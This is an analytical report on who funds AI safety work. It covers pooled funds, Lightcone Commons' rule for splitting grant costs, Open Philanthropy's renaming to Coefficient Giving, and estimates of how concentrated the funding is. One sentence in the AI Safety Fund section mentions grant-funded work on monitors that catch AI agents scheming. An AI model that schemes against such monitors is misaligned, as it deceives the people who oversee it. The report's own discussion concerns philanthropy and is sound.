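Small donors gain the most from pooling their money. Someone with $5,000 to give can't hire staff to compare forty research proposals, but a thousand such donors can share the cost of a decent team.

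Whether a pooled fund makes the field less concentrated depends mostly on who contributes to it. A fund with twenty donors who each supply 5% can keep operating if any one of them leaves, but a fund that gets 70% of its money from one person is mostly that person's money with a different team choosing the grants.

### Four funds and their donors

The AI Safety Fund, run by an association of AI companies called the Frontier Model Forum, is unusually open about its donors. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists as donors the Forum's founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and philanthropic partners such as Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. It does not mention Moskovitz or Good Ventures. But it gives no amount for any donor, so the companies could have supplied most of the money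 or very little of it.

The fund has had over $10 million in total. It chose its latest 11 grantees from over 100 proposals and gave them more than $5 million of that money. Apollo Research is using its grant to build monitors that catch AI agents scheming, and SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. The results could embarrass the companies that helped pay for the work. A testing group that takes this money shifts a little of its dependence from Moskovitz to the companies whose products it tests.

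An outside body, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum began managing the fund itself. The donors stayed the same, but their money now reached grantees through the companies' own association. The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrow research projects, which suggests that it doesn't expect much more money.

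Outsiders can see who runs the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the EA Funds, and most of what it pays for, but not who donates to it. From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund recommended $13.0 million and paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, an average of about $37,000, according to a report signed by Bergal, Zhang and four colleagues. It accepted half of the applications that passed an initial screening. At their own request, the public reports omit 52 grantees, whose grants total $1.41 million, about 11% of the money recommended. Some of these people may not want a future employer to find the grant in a search.

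The fund doesn't seem to publish a full list of donors. Open Philanthropy was supplying a substantial part of the fund's budget by 2023, so Good Ventures' money probably funded some of those 327 grants.

Even less is public about who funds the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which JueYan Zhang manages. Its early grants for technical research suggest that it chooses grants independently. But it doesn't seem to publish a donor list, so outsiders can't tell whether it has also brought new money to the field.

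Founders Pledge is a charity whose members, mostly entrepreneurs, promise to give away part of what they make when they sell their companies. Its researchers choose the grants for its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which covers nuclear and biological dangers as well as AI. Founders Pledge describes the fund's grants publicly but doesn't seem to list its donors. Members made their money in many different businesses, so the fund is probably less tied to one fortune than most of its peers, though this is a guess.

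| Fund | Donors | Who chooses the grants | Size | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISTOF | Several, apparently unlisted | Zhang's team | Unclear | The manager but not the donors |
| AI Safety Fund | Four AI companies and philanthropic partners | The Forum, previously Meridian | Over $10 million in all | Donors and grantees, but not what each donor gave |
| Long-Term Future Fund | The public and larger donors, with no full list | Named fund managers | $13.0 million recommended in 16 months | Managers and most grants |
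| Founders Pledge fund | Members and other donors, apparently unlisted | Founders Pledge's researchers | Unclear | Grants but not donors |

Only one of the four has a public donor list, and its donors include the companies that safety groups are supposed to watch.

Other pools draw more on money from outside the main AI safety funders. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, leads a coalition called the Alignment Project, which had £27 million and 60 projects in its first group of grantees, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Humanity AI (2026), an initiative of several American foundations, opened a $10 million call in September for community-led work on education, jobs and culture. A lab that studies deceptive AI models could apply to the Alignment Project but would have little chance with Humanity AI, so new money for AI in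 general doesn't necessarily give AI safety groups another funder.

### Why each funder wants to give last

Investors want to be early because early money buys a larger stake in a good company, but donors get nothing extra for being early. They face what economists call the free-rider problem. According to Lightcone Commons, a platform for shared grant rounds, a donor does better by going last, because others will already have funded some of what the donor wants, leaving more money for the things only that donor cares about.

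Suppose two funders, A and B, have $100,000 each. Both want a testing lab to get the $100,000 it needs to survive, and each also has a favourite project that the other doesn't care about. Each scores the lab's survival at 3 points and a $100,000 grant to its own favourite at 2. The table shows A's score and then B's.

| | B offers to pay | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A offers to pay** | 4 and 4 (they split the cost) | 3 and 5 |
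| **A waits** | 5 and 3 | 2 and 2 (the lab closes) |

Either funder would rather pay the whole bill than lose the lab, because paying gives it a payoff of 3 instead of 2. But each does best by waiting for the other to pay. If both wait too long, the lab's staff will have found other jobs before either funder agrees to pay, and both funders get the worst result in the table.

When donors wait for each other to fund a group, the one that can wait more convincingly gets the other to pay. A dominant donor is bad at this because everyone knows that it has the money, employs people to look for funding gaps and doesn't want good groups to close. Smaller donors can therefore leave the well-known groups to Good Ventures and spend their own money elsewhere. That may be a sensible use of a small budget, and it gets unusual projects funded, but it also leaves the well-known groups with a single large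 funder, which neither the donors nor the groups wanted.

The dominant donor can free-ride too, by cutting its grant whenever somebody else turns up.

Donors to an ordinary pooled fund have already handed over their money by the time grants are made, so they can't hold back on a particular grant to see whether someone else will pay for it. But they can still hold back from giving to the fund to see whether others will fill it.

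### How Lightcone Commons splits a bill

Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the discussion forum LessWrong, launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026. It adapts the S-process software that Lightcone's staff helped build for Tallinn's programmes. Each funder keeps control of its own money until the end of a round, so Lightcone Commons isn't strictly a pooled fund.

Each evaluator writes a funding order, which shows where the next dollar should go, as the curves do in SFF's rounds. A funder can write its own order or defer to evaluators within it, for example by following one person's order for the first $1 million and another's for the next. The software then shows the funder which grants its money would fund.

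Funders see all this before they commit anything. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, told Chen that this was the main attraction for a rich person who doesn't want to build a foundation and trust its staff with a fortune. A funder who dislikes the result can give less or leave. If one changes its amount, the others can change theirs, and the round closes only when all of them approve. They then have two months to pay, and Lightcone Commons permanently bars any funder who doesn't.

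When several funders want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to what each is giving away in that round. If a project costs *C*, and a funder is giving *b* out of a combined total of *B* from everyone who wants the project, that funder pays

*C* × *b* / *B*.

Three funders giving $10 million, $2 million and $500,000, or $12.5 million in total, might all want to fund the same $250,000 project.

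| Funder's total for the round | Share of the bill | Payment | Payment as part of its total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 80% | $200,000 | 2% |
| $2 million | 16% | $40,000 | 2% |
| $500,000 | 4% | $10,000 | 2% |

The rule works like a flat tax, with each funder contributing 2% of its money. This seems fair and saves the largest funder $50,000 compared with paying alone, but that funder still pays 80% of the total. The rule implements in software the "fair share" that Karnofsky described at Open Philanthropy, and it does just as little to reduce a group's dependence on its largest funder.

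A budget-share cap would split the bill differently. If no funder could pay more than half, the largest would pay $125,000 and the other two would together have to pay the same amount. That is 1.25% of the largest funder's money and 5% of theirs, so the smaller funders would have to give four times as much, relative to their budgets, to make the project less dependent on the largest. Lightcone Commons chose fairness between funders, and a grantee that cares more about independence would presumably have to turn down some of the money.

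If the largest funder withdrew, the other two could still fund the project, provided they were willing to cover the full cost. They would pay $200,000 and $50,000, which is 10% of their money instead of 2%. Together they could afford ten projects of this size, whereas all three funders could have afforded fifty.

Funders don't have to agree on how much a project should get. If the smallest funder thinks it deserves only $100,000, all three split the first $100,000 and the other two split the remaining $150,000. They pay $205,000, $41,000 and $4,000, so the largest funder's share rises slightly to 82%.

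### Ways to pay less than a fair share

The rule depends on funders being honest about what they want. If the $500,000 funder hides its interest in the project, it saves $10,000 and the others cover the difference. The $10 million funder would save $200,000 by doing the same, so the funder that everyone else relies on has the most to gain from hiding its interest.

Evaluators can also hide their interest in a shared favourite, as in SFF's rounds. Habryka wants funders to move last partly so that they can check the evaluators' reasoning and send less money through anyone who hides their interest. By default, all funders and other evaluators can see an evaluator's orders, which should help. A funder that supplies 40% of the round would be harder to discipline. The other funders could cut their own contributions in protest, but that would hurt the projects.

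A funder can also pay less without hiding anything, because the rule counts only the money it brings to the round. If the largest funder brings $2 million to the round and gives away its other $8 million elsewhere, its share of the $250,000 bill falls from $200,000 to about $111,000, the same as the funder whose entire budget is $2 million.

Moskovitz tentatively planned to bring about $5 million to the first round, so the software treats him as a medium-sized donor, even though Coefficient Giving was allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks that year. That is reasonable for dividing one round's costs, but anyone who judged the field by the platform would badly underestimate how much he funds.

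### Who paid for the first round

Lightcone Commons expected to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round and to hold another round every three months. Applications closed on August 23. By November, Lightcone Commons had decided the grants and published a report on its website about what it funded. The table uses the tentative list of funders from July, which the funders could change until the end.

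| Funder | Tentative amount | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | $10 million | 41% |
| Moskovitz | About $5 million | 21% |
| Two anonymous donors | At least $5 million | 21% |
| Long-Term Future Fund and ARM Fund | About $4 million | 16% |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton and Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $300,000 | 1% |

Moskovitz, usually the largest funder, was not the largest this time, and no one person supplied half the money. The funding was well spread by the standards of AI safety, but two men still supplied about 62% of it, and both their fortunes may be heavily invested in AI.

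Tallinn and Moskovitz were also more closely linked in this round than the table suggests. Tallinn would give his $10 million only if other funders gave $10 million too. The others on the list gave about $14.3 million, but without Moskovitz's $5 million they would have fallen short, unless one of the anonymous donors gave more than the minimum. On those figures, his withdrawal could have taken $15 million out of the round. The condition was a good way to discourage free-riding, since it gave the other funders a reason not to wait. But it made the round more fragile, because losing the second-largest funder could have meant losing the largest as well.

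Caleb Parikh leads both the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM (AI Risk Mitigation) Fund, and he was also one of the evaluators, so the two funds should probably be counted as one independent decision-maker. Their $4 million came from other donors. If any of it came from Moskovitz, his true share of the round was higher than 21%.

### Who chose, and who paid them

Lightcone Commons named seven evaluators for the first round: Parikh, Habryka, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, and the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Elizabeth Van Nostrand. Funders could bring in others. None of the seven works for Coefficient Giving, so a group that its staff had turned down would be assessed by different people. But most of the seven have spent years in the same community, and Soares also took part in SFF's 2025 round, so their mistakes are likely to overlap.

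Habryka advises a funder to set aside about 10 hours to get to know unfamiliar evaluators, and about 50 to choose projects directly. Fifty hours is a lot of work for someone giving $100,000, so most small funders will probably defer to evaluators. If so, the number of people making decisions will depend more on the number of trusted evaluators than on the number of funders.

Funders pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, though large ones get a discount. Evaluators receive 2% of the money funders direct through them, and the platform keeps 3%. At the full rate, the $250,000 project would cost its funders another $12,500, and a $20 million round would bring in $1 million.

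Lightspeed Grants, the platform's predecessor, paid its evaluators differently. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, someone familiar with its costs put them at $20,000 for each of five evaluators, plus about eight months of staff time. Evaluator pay therefore totaled $100,000 for a round that recommended $9.62 million. At 2%, the evaluators would have shared about $192,000, divided according to how much money each attracted.

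Better pay should attract better evaluators, and it lets a fund or research group do the job as an organisation. But it also makes large funders more important to evaluators. At the full rate, an evaluator who handled all of Tallinn's $10 million would earn $200,000, while one who handled all of a $500,000 funder's money would earn $10,000. Even honest evaluators will naturally spend more time on the questions the biggest funder asks.

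### What the organiser controls

The people who run a shared round have power over it even if they put in no money. Habryka gave Chen an example from SFF when explaining why he wanted to build an alternative. By his account, SFF's managers suddenly stopped all speculation grants to advocacy organisations in their 2026 round, after about 25 groups had been led to expect the money. He guessed that this held up between $3 million and $10 million. Habryka was about to launch a rival, so his account is hardly neutral, and SFF may have had good legal or practical reasons. But if he is roughly right, a few managers held up grants that SFF's chosen grant approvers were willing to make.

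In Lightcone Commons, nobody can veto another funder's grant. This protects unpopular groups because they need only one willing funder, whereas in a pooled fund they would have to persuade its team.

Habryka still has a good deal of influence. He is one of the evaluators and picks the others, except for those whom funders bring. His staff rate each application from one to five stars before the evaluators read it. If funders keep changing their amounts in response to each other, he can remove one of them from the round. He can also refuse to send a grant through Lightcone's nonprofit, although the funder could then pay the grantee directly.

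SFF's software tries to spread funding by boosting applicants who accept matching pledges. Lightcone Commons weakens that approach by treating a pledge as ordinary evidence about whether a grant is worth making. Its rule spreads the cost among funders already in the round, but a group gets no bonus for finding a donor outside it.

### Does a pool hide its largest donor?

A critic of AI safety's funders could reasonably say that pooling makes things worse by obscuring who funds whom. If Good Ventures gives a think tank $1 million directly, the foundation's tax return lists the think tank. If the money goes through a pooled fund, the return lists only the fund. The more of the fund's money comes from Good Ventures, the more misleading the fund's name becomes, even if nobody intends it.

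In the earlier example, a group gets 45% of its budget directly from Good Ventures and 30% from a pooled fund. If the fund keeps its donors private, Good Ventures' true share could be anywhere from 45% to 75%, a range as wide as the fund's share of the budget. If a group moved from direct grants to pooled ones, each dollar moved would make its dependence on Good Ventures harder to assess, even if that dependence stayed the same.

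The objection is strongest against funds that keep their donors private, such as AISTOF. It is weaker against the AI Safety Fund and Lightcone Commons, which published the names of most of their large donors. Even so, people have to look up the fund to find those names, and visitors to a grantee's website may not think to do so.

Payment records don't necessarily show who funded a group. A funder in a Lightcone Commons round can send money through Lightcone's nonprofit or pay the grantee from its own donor-advised fund, company or bank account. Two groups with the same backers could therefore have completely different names in their records.

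People inside the platform can see far more. Funders, evaluators and people with a budget for quick grants can read applications by default, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*. Evaluators can share their written reasons with everyone on the platform except the applicants. This openness probably improves the grants, but it doesn't help a Senate aide who wants to know who paid for a report.

Shared rounds can also make the field's funding look larger than it is. The Survival and Flourishing Fund put the total for its second round of 2023 at $21.29 million, including Lightspeed's grants. Adding Lightspeed's own total to that figure would count $9.62 million twice. The same could easily happen with the Long-Term Future Fund's $2 million, which belongs in both the fund's accounts and Lightcone Commons' total.

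However, it would be misleading to report only that Moskovitz funded a project if the Long-Term Future Fund's managers chose it and he had never heard of it. The managers are the people to question about that decision. A grantee could name both the fund and its largest donor to avoid hiding either one's role.

To do that, the grantee needs to know who the largest donor is. Lightcone Commons is in the best position to disclose this because its software already has to calculate what each funder owes for each project. It could publish each funder's share next to every grant, as SFF has done, and identify anonymous donors by number. Other pools, such as Longview's, could disclose their largest original donor's share without naming the donor, including any money that arrived through another fund. In the example above, a statement that no donor supplied more than 40% of the pool would lower the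 top of the range from 75% to 57% without identifying anyone.

Some organisers already tell applicants whose money is on offer. Lightcone Commons hosts a fund for work on how people reason and find the truth, and its application page, *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, names the sponsor, a research nonprofit called Ought, at the top. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for about $10 million of projects on countries other than the United States and China, names Astralis and its partner, Macroscopic, but not the dozen or more donors behind Astralis.

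Donors who want privacy are the hardest case. Lightcone Commons' two anonymous donors planned to give at least $5 million between them, about as much as Moskovitz. They may be the new donors the field has been looking for, or close associates of someone already on the list. Lightcone could settle this without naming them by stating whether their money has any connection to Tallinn, Moskovitz or an AI company.

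## Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

On November 18, 2025, Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving and extended a model it had already tried with two grantmaking programmes, funds that other donors could join, to all of them. The funds matter more than the name for understanding whose money pays for AI safety, though the name got most of the attention.

### How the name changed

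Naina Bajekal joined Open Philanthropy in the summer of 2024 as its first director of communications, and one of her first tasks was to review how it presented itself. According to her later account for Coefficient Giving, the leadership team met in February 2025 and debated whether to keep the name and refresh the website or to replace both. They decided to look for a new name and use it only if they loved it.

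A naming agency then proposed "Coefficient Giving". In mathematics, a coefficient is a number that multiplies something else, and the organisation hoped to multiply the effect of other people's money. It also liked that the name contains "co", for collaboration, and "efficient", for cost-effectiveness. Staff learned the name at a retreat in October. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS that the decision was Alexander Berger's.

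The organisation had already begun to describe its main donor differently. Its March 2025 review, listed under Coefficient Giving's *Annual Reviews*, called Good Ventures "our main funder". By October, Coefficient Giving was using "our largest funding partner", which suggests several partners.

The AI programme was renamed five weeks before the organisation. It had been called Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence, and some people had concluded that Open Philanthropy opposed AI or technology in general. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) announced the new name, Navigating Transformative AI, with the same priorities and nearly all the programme's money still going towards preventing catastrophes. Both the programme and the organisation changed names between September and December, but the team stayed the same.

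### The reasons it gave

The reason most relevant to concentration was that many outsiders treated Open Philanthropy as another name for Good Ventures. Bajekal called this "a fair assumption given where we started, but not quite true anymore". She was in effect conceding that critics who described Open Philanthropy's grants as Moskovitz's money had mostly been right. "Not quite true" seems about right for 2025, when roughly four fifths of the money still came from Good Ventures.

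People also confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organisations. According to *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, a staff post on the Effective Altruism Forum, some journalists thought it was part of OpenAI, and some potential grantees thought it belonged to the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's network. Senator Cruz had made a similar mistake in 2024 when he called it the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI. The name probably contributed, though he may have been thinking more of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI.

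The word "Open" had also become awkward because the organisation published less than it once had. When it chose the name in 2014, it published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and even wrote about the possible downsides of new hires. Bajekal said that this level of transparency "didn't scale well", and that openness was still one of the organisation's values but no longer the centre of its identity. The organisation had stopped publishing most of those notes well before it changed its name, and it was honest about that, though a critic could fairly say that a funder this powerful should have worked harder to live up to its old name.

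Berger gave a slightly different account in an interview with Vox, reposted as QOSHE's *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025). Asked what problem the old arrangement had failed to solve, he said the change wasn't meant to solve one. He said Open Philanthropy had always wanted to help many donors and could now do so because it was close to helping Tuna and Moskovitz give at the pace they wanted.

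This is hard to reconcile with Berger's statement a year earlier that the field's reliance on one funder was a structural risk. Perhaps he was talking about the field then and only about the organisation here. He was also addressing potential donors, who would probably rather join a successful effort than fix a weakness.

Coefficient Giving did not list making Moskovitz less visible among its reasons for the change, and the launch suggests that this wasn't a hidden aim either. Good Ventures relaunched its website on the same day, with a personal reflection from Moskovitz and Tuna. The Coefficient Giving (2025) press release named both of them in its second paragraph and quoted Tuna. Coefficient Giving also added notes to articles from that October to tell readers that it had published them under its former name.

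### From programmes to funds

Staff in each Open Philanthropy programme looked for grants in one area, such as AI or farm animal welfare, and recommended most of them to Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's funds do the same work but pool money from Good Ventures and other donors.

Two funds already worked this way. The Lead Exposure Action Fund, which aims to reduce lead poisoning in poorer countries, started in 2024 with over $125 million from a dozen partners. The Abundance and Growth Fund followed in 2025 with over $120 million for work on economic growth and scientific progress. After November 18, every programme worked the same way.

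Donors who want to choose their own grants can still use the advisory service. Staff write them lists of possible grants, which Berger called "menus" in his essay for Coefficient Giving (2025).

Letting donors pick a fund gives them some influence over how much each cause gets, but only if Good Ventures doesn't offset their gifts. Suppose Good Ventures plans to put $400 million into the AI fund and $100 million into farm animal welfare, and then a new donor gives the AI fund $20 million. If Good Ventures then moves $20 million from the AI fund to farm animal welfare, the AI fund still has $400 million, and the new donor's money has in effect gone to farm animal welfare.

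The Forum post suggests that this won't happen, or at least not fully. It accepts that donors' choices might move the split between funds away from what staff would consider ideal. But this hardly affects the AI fund's dependence on Good Ventures, which in this example supplies about 95% of the fund whether or not it moves its money.

Very little changed inside the organisation. The team that trained and recruited people to work on catastrophic risks now drew on two funds, Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities, but kept the same members, structure and work. Coefficient Giving kept its method for choosing causes and said it would continue everything Good Ventures had been funding. It expected its partnership with Good Ventures to grow.

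### What the new pages disclose

Each fund now has a page that describes its work and names the contributors who agree to be named. Coefficient Giving promised only names, so these lists, like the AI Safety Fund's, leave out how much each contributor gave.

In global health, for example, Coefficient Giving (2026) launched the Health Aid Transition Fund in September with $165 million to help poorer countries adjust to cuts in foreign aid. It named the fund's backers as Good Ventures, the Livelihood Impact Fund and "a private donor". That description does not show whether Good Ventures supplied most of the money or only a small part.

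The change to grant records is a clearer loss of transparency. Coefficient Giving replaced Open Philanthropy's central database of all its grants with a separate set of "featured" grants for each fund. A reporter who wants to know how much RAND has received now has to check every fund that might have paid it, and she can't tell whether the "featured" grants include them all.

The practical damage is limited. Manifund could still use the separate lists to count about $409 million in AI-related grants for 2025, and the Good Ventures Foundation's tax return must still list the grants it pays directly. Few private donors publish as much. But the organisation was inviting outsiders to see it as more than Good Ventures, and a complete, searchable list with a column for the original donor would have let them check whether it was.

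### How much money comes from other donors

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, up from over $100 million in 2024. The letter doesn't give a total for 2024, but it says that giving grew by over 50% in 2025, which implies about $670 million the year before.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
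|---|---|---|---|
| Other donors | $100 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| Good Ventures (the remainder) | $570 million | $800 million | $230 million |
| Total | $670 million | $1,000 million | $330 million |
| Other donors' share | 15% | 20% | |

These figures are rough, since most are calculated from numbers that Coefficient Giving gave only as "over" a round sum, but they show why people can describe the same year so differently. Outside money doubled, and its share of the total rose by about five percentage points. Good Ventures still supplied around 70% of the growth, so the organisation was handling more of the couple's money than ever.

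The outside money seems to come from new people. Tuna said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice to Other Donors* (2025) that most of the funding partners didn't belong to the effective altruism community. One of them was Anna McKelvey, who helped pay for the work on lead with her husband Jim, a co-founder of the payments company Square. She preferred to give through groups of donors because it saved them from hiring their own experts. But most of the outside money over those two years went to global health.

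The share may fall again even if the outside money keeps growing, because Good Ventures wants to spend faster. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reported that Good Ventures had committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommended charities for 2026, as much as Coefficient Giving had directed to all causes in 2025, and another $3.5 billion for the following two years. Reid attributed the increase mainly to the couple's wish to give sooner.

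Coefficient Giving was also allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026. Those two commitments alone come to $2 billion. Other donors would have to supply $400 million to keep their share at a fifth, so they could double their giving for a second year running without making the organisation any less dependent on Good Ventures.

### Does a shared fund suit AI safety?

Coefficient Giving told potential AI donors that in policy work it typically advised donors separately instead of pooling their money centrally. Less than seven weeks later, every programme became a fund.

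The two positions are compatible only because Coefficient Giving kept the older method. Berger's essay recommended individual menus for donors who wanted to make their own decisions, and for areas where a wider range of funders was especially important. AI policy is one such area. In September 2026 or soon after, Coefficient Giving hired Joe Huston to lead its partnerships team and expand its tailored advice to major donors, so the fund hasn't replaced that service.

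Suppose a well-known conservative has $2 million for AI policy and Good Ventures has put $400 million into the AI fund. If she adds her money to the fund, it makes up about 0.5% of the total. A right-of-centre think tank that then gets $1 million from the fund has, in effect, received $5,000 from her and $995,000 from Moskovitz and Tuna. If she instead gives $500,000 directly to each of four think tanks, she might supply half the budget of each, and all four can put her name on their websites.

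A lab that tests AI models cares less about its donors' politics, so a pooled fund might suit it better. But the lab would still depend on Good Ventures. If it wants no more than half its budget to come from the couple behind Good Ventures, it has to count almost every dollar from this pool as theirs.

The lead fund had a much easier start. Before it began, philanthropists spent under $15 million a year on lead poisoning. A donor who had previously worked with Open Philanthropy became interested in lead independently and suggested a pooled fund. According to *Multidonor funds*, Coefficient Giving's guide for potential partners, annual funding rose to over $70 million in the fund's first year. A few donors giving $10 million each could change who paid for that field. If Good Ventures contributes $400 million to AI, other donors would have to add another $400 million to bring its share down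 to half. That is twice what they gave to all of Coefficient Giving's causes in 2025.

Coefficient Giving hasn't said how much of its AI money comes from outside donors, but its other figures give a rough upper limit. If most of the $200 million in outside money in 2025 went to global health, as it did over the two years combined, less than $100 million was left for everything else, including AI, farm animals and economic growth. Even if AI got all of that, it would be less than a quarter of the $409 million in public AI grants, and the true share is probably far lower.

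Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. That $111 million increase is slightly more than the estimated increase in outside money across every cause. Good Ventures presumably paid for most of it.

Like the other funds, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund has a page where outside donors can agree to be named. The essays and press release that launched the funds didn't name any outside AI donors. Even an up-to-date list would leave out donors who wanted privacy, and probably also those who took advice and then paid grantees themselves. The individual AI donors Coefficient Giving was already advising didn't have to join the fund. The list could therefore omit a good deal of outside support, and the donors it did include might each have given very little.

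### Did the name come late or early?

There is a good case that the new name reflects how the organisation had already changed. By November 2025 the lead fund was more than a year old, outside money had already doubled that year, and the partnerships team had grown from two people to ten. Keeping a name that people associate with one couple would have misdescribed the organisation and made it harder to recruit the next donor. Tuna now calls it "an explicitly multidonor organization", and for global health that is a reasonable description.

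Coefficient Giving applied the new label to all its funds on the same day, but for AI safety it was premature. The funds with a known group of donors worked on lead and growth. The press release gave three examples of the new funds, none of them the AI fund, and the guide for potential partners likewise mentioned lead, growth and upcoming work in global health. Since then, Coefficient Giving has announced new multi-donor funds for health aid and a Strep A vaccine. Its biggest new AI effort, Project Tailwind, is a search for founders to start new safety organisations. Those organisations will need more funding, which by default will come from Good Ventures.

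Calling a fund multi-donor before it has many donors isn't necessarily misleading, because a fund has to exist before anyone can join it, and few rich people want to join what looks like another couple's private project. Berger wrote in his 2026 letter that the new name had already helped the organisation work with more donors, but he gave no figures. The doubling in 2025 isn't evidence of this, because the press release that introduced the name had already reported it. A rise in outside money for AI during 2026 would be better evidence, and Coefficient Giving could settle the question by publishing that figure.

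Having more donors could also make the organisation more cautious. Berger warned in the same letter that working with other donors would bring a natural temptation to avoid risk, and said he wanted to keep making bets that looked weird. If the organisation stops making those bets, AI safety could end up with a narrower range of funded projects despite having more donors. Groups that already struggle to get money from Good Ventures would then be worse off.

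### How people reacted

Reporters mostly accepted the organisation's own account. Vox presented the change as a move from one anchor donor to many. The Chronicle of Philanthropy carried an Associated Press interview with Tuna that focused on the offer of free advice. It included two facts useful to a sceptic, that outside donors had mostly paid for global health and that Open Philanthropy had given more than $580 million to AI safety, but didn't connect them. Bill Gates said in the press release that the change could bring other donors into neglected areas.

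On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers work for Coefficient Giving's grantees, commenters mainly discussed how the name sounded. Several found it nerdy or clunky, and one doubted that multimillionaires would like it any better than the public. Others suggested abbreviations, and "CoGi" was an early favourite. A more serious complaint was that organisations in the movement change their names too often, which costs money and confuses people. The commenters hardly discussed who would pay for the new funds. They may have been too used to Good Ventures' role to see anything to discuss, or reluctant to raise it under a post by their largest funder.

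InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks advocacy groups and their donors from a conservative viewpoint, was less friendly. It calls Coefficient Giving a left-of-center grantmaking coalition, treats the new name as a rebrand, and says nearly all of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. It also lists the couple's large donations to Democratic campaigns.

InfluenceWatch's claim about the money is right for the organisation's whole history. Outside donors gave a little over $300 million in 2024 and 2025, or about 6% of the more than $5 billion it has directed since 2014. But the claim is based on a web page that InfluenceWatch consulted in October 2020, and it would be wrong for 2025 alone, when outside donors supplied about a fifth of the money. For AI safety funding, "nearly all" is probably still closer to the truth than "multi-donor".

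The entry's account of the organisation's structure is also confusing. It says that Coefficient Giving branched off in 2025 to make grants independently while the older partnership with Good Ventures continued, but then says that Good Ventures makes all its grants through Coefficient Giving. It also notes that Tuna formed a nonprofit called Open Philanthropy Advisors in late 2024, which the announcement of the new name didn't mention. The rebrand didn't create the confusion, since the organisation had several legal entities long before it changed its name. But a Senate aide with ten minutes to prepare for a meeting is unlikely to understand a structure that a website set up to trace donors can't describe consistently.

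## Who pays, who decides and who is named after these steps

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the AI safety money that Manifund could find for 2025, and will likely supply about 54% in 2026. This drop in concentration is probably real, but it depends on rough estimates for funders that publish little, and it looks smaller when the money is traced to the fortunes it came from.

### Coefficient Giving's share

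The table uses the November 1 edition of Manifund's guide to the field's funders. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026 (expected) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis | No figure | | 100 | 5% |
| SFF | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
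| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
| AISTOF | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 3% | 53 | 3% |
| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of everyone's shares. It equals 1 if one funder supplies everything and 0.1 if ten funders supply equal amounts. The index for this list falls from 0.54 to 0.33. Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized funders, which rises from 1.8 to 3.

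Coefficient Giving's share of the total fell even though its giving more than doubled, because other funders' combined giving grew from $157 million to $852 million.

The second-largest entry for 2026, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, is a weak estimate. The foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund based the estimate on a statement in June that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November the foundation hadn't published a list of them. Its programme also covers biological security and the effects of AI on young people, which many people wouldn't call AI safety. Without the foundation, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 is 62% and the index is 0.42.

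Longview's figure is a target that Longview withdrew, so the true amount could be higher or lower. The guide's earlier estimate of $350 million came from doubling half a year's growth in a total on Longview's website. Using that estimate would lower Coefficient Giving's share to 50%.

Coefficient Giving's public lists are also incomplete. By mid-October they showed $287 million in 2026 grants from the two funds that Manifund counts, but Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $352 million in August alone for technical AI safety, security and training. The lists omitted the $160 million for Resolution and a new grant of more than $70 million for Redwood Research. If the 2025 lists have similar gaps, Coefficient Giving's share that year was above 72%.

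A different problem with the $1 billion for 2026 is that it counts commitments that grantees will spend over several years. Redwood's money is for two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI is for three.

Double counting matters less. Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own small grants, so some dollars are counted under both names. The Long-Term Future Fund's money is counted again under Lightcone Commons. But removing Lightcone Commons, BlueDot and Manifund from the 2026 list raises Coefficient Giving's share only from 54% to 56%.

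None of these changes to the 2026 estimate brings the share back to 72%, so it probably did fall. The exact size of the fall is much less certain.

### Two counts that cover more years

Manifund also runs Trace, a database of individual grants. According to *Announcing Trace*, the database started with $2.8 billion in grants from over 700 funders. By November it listed $3.5 billion in grants.

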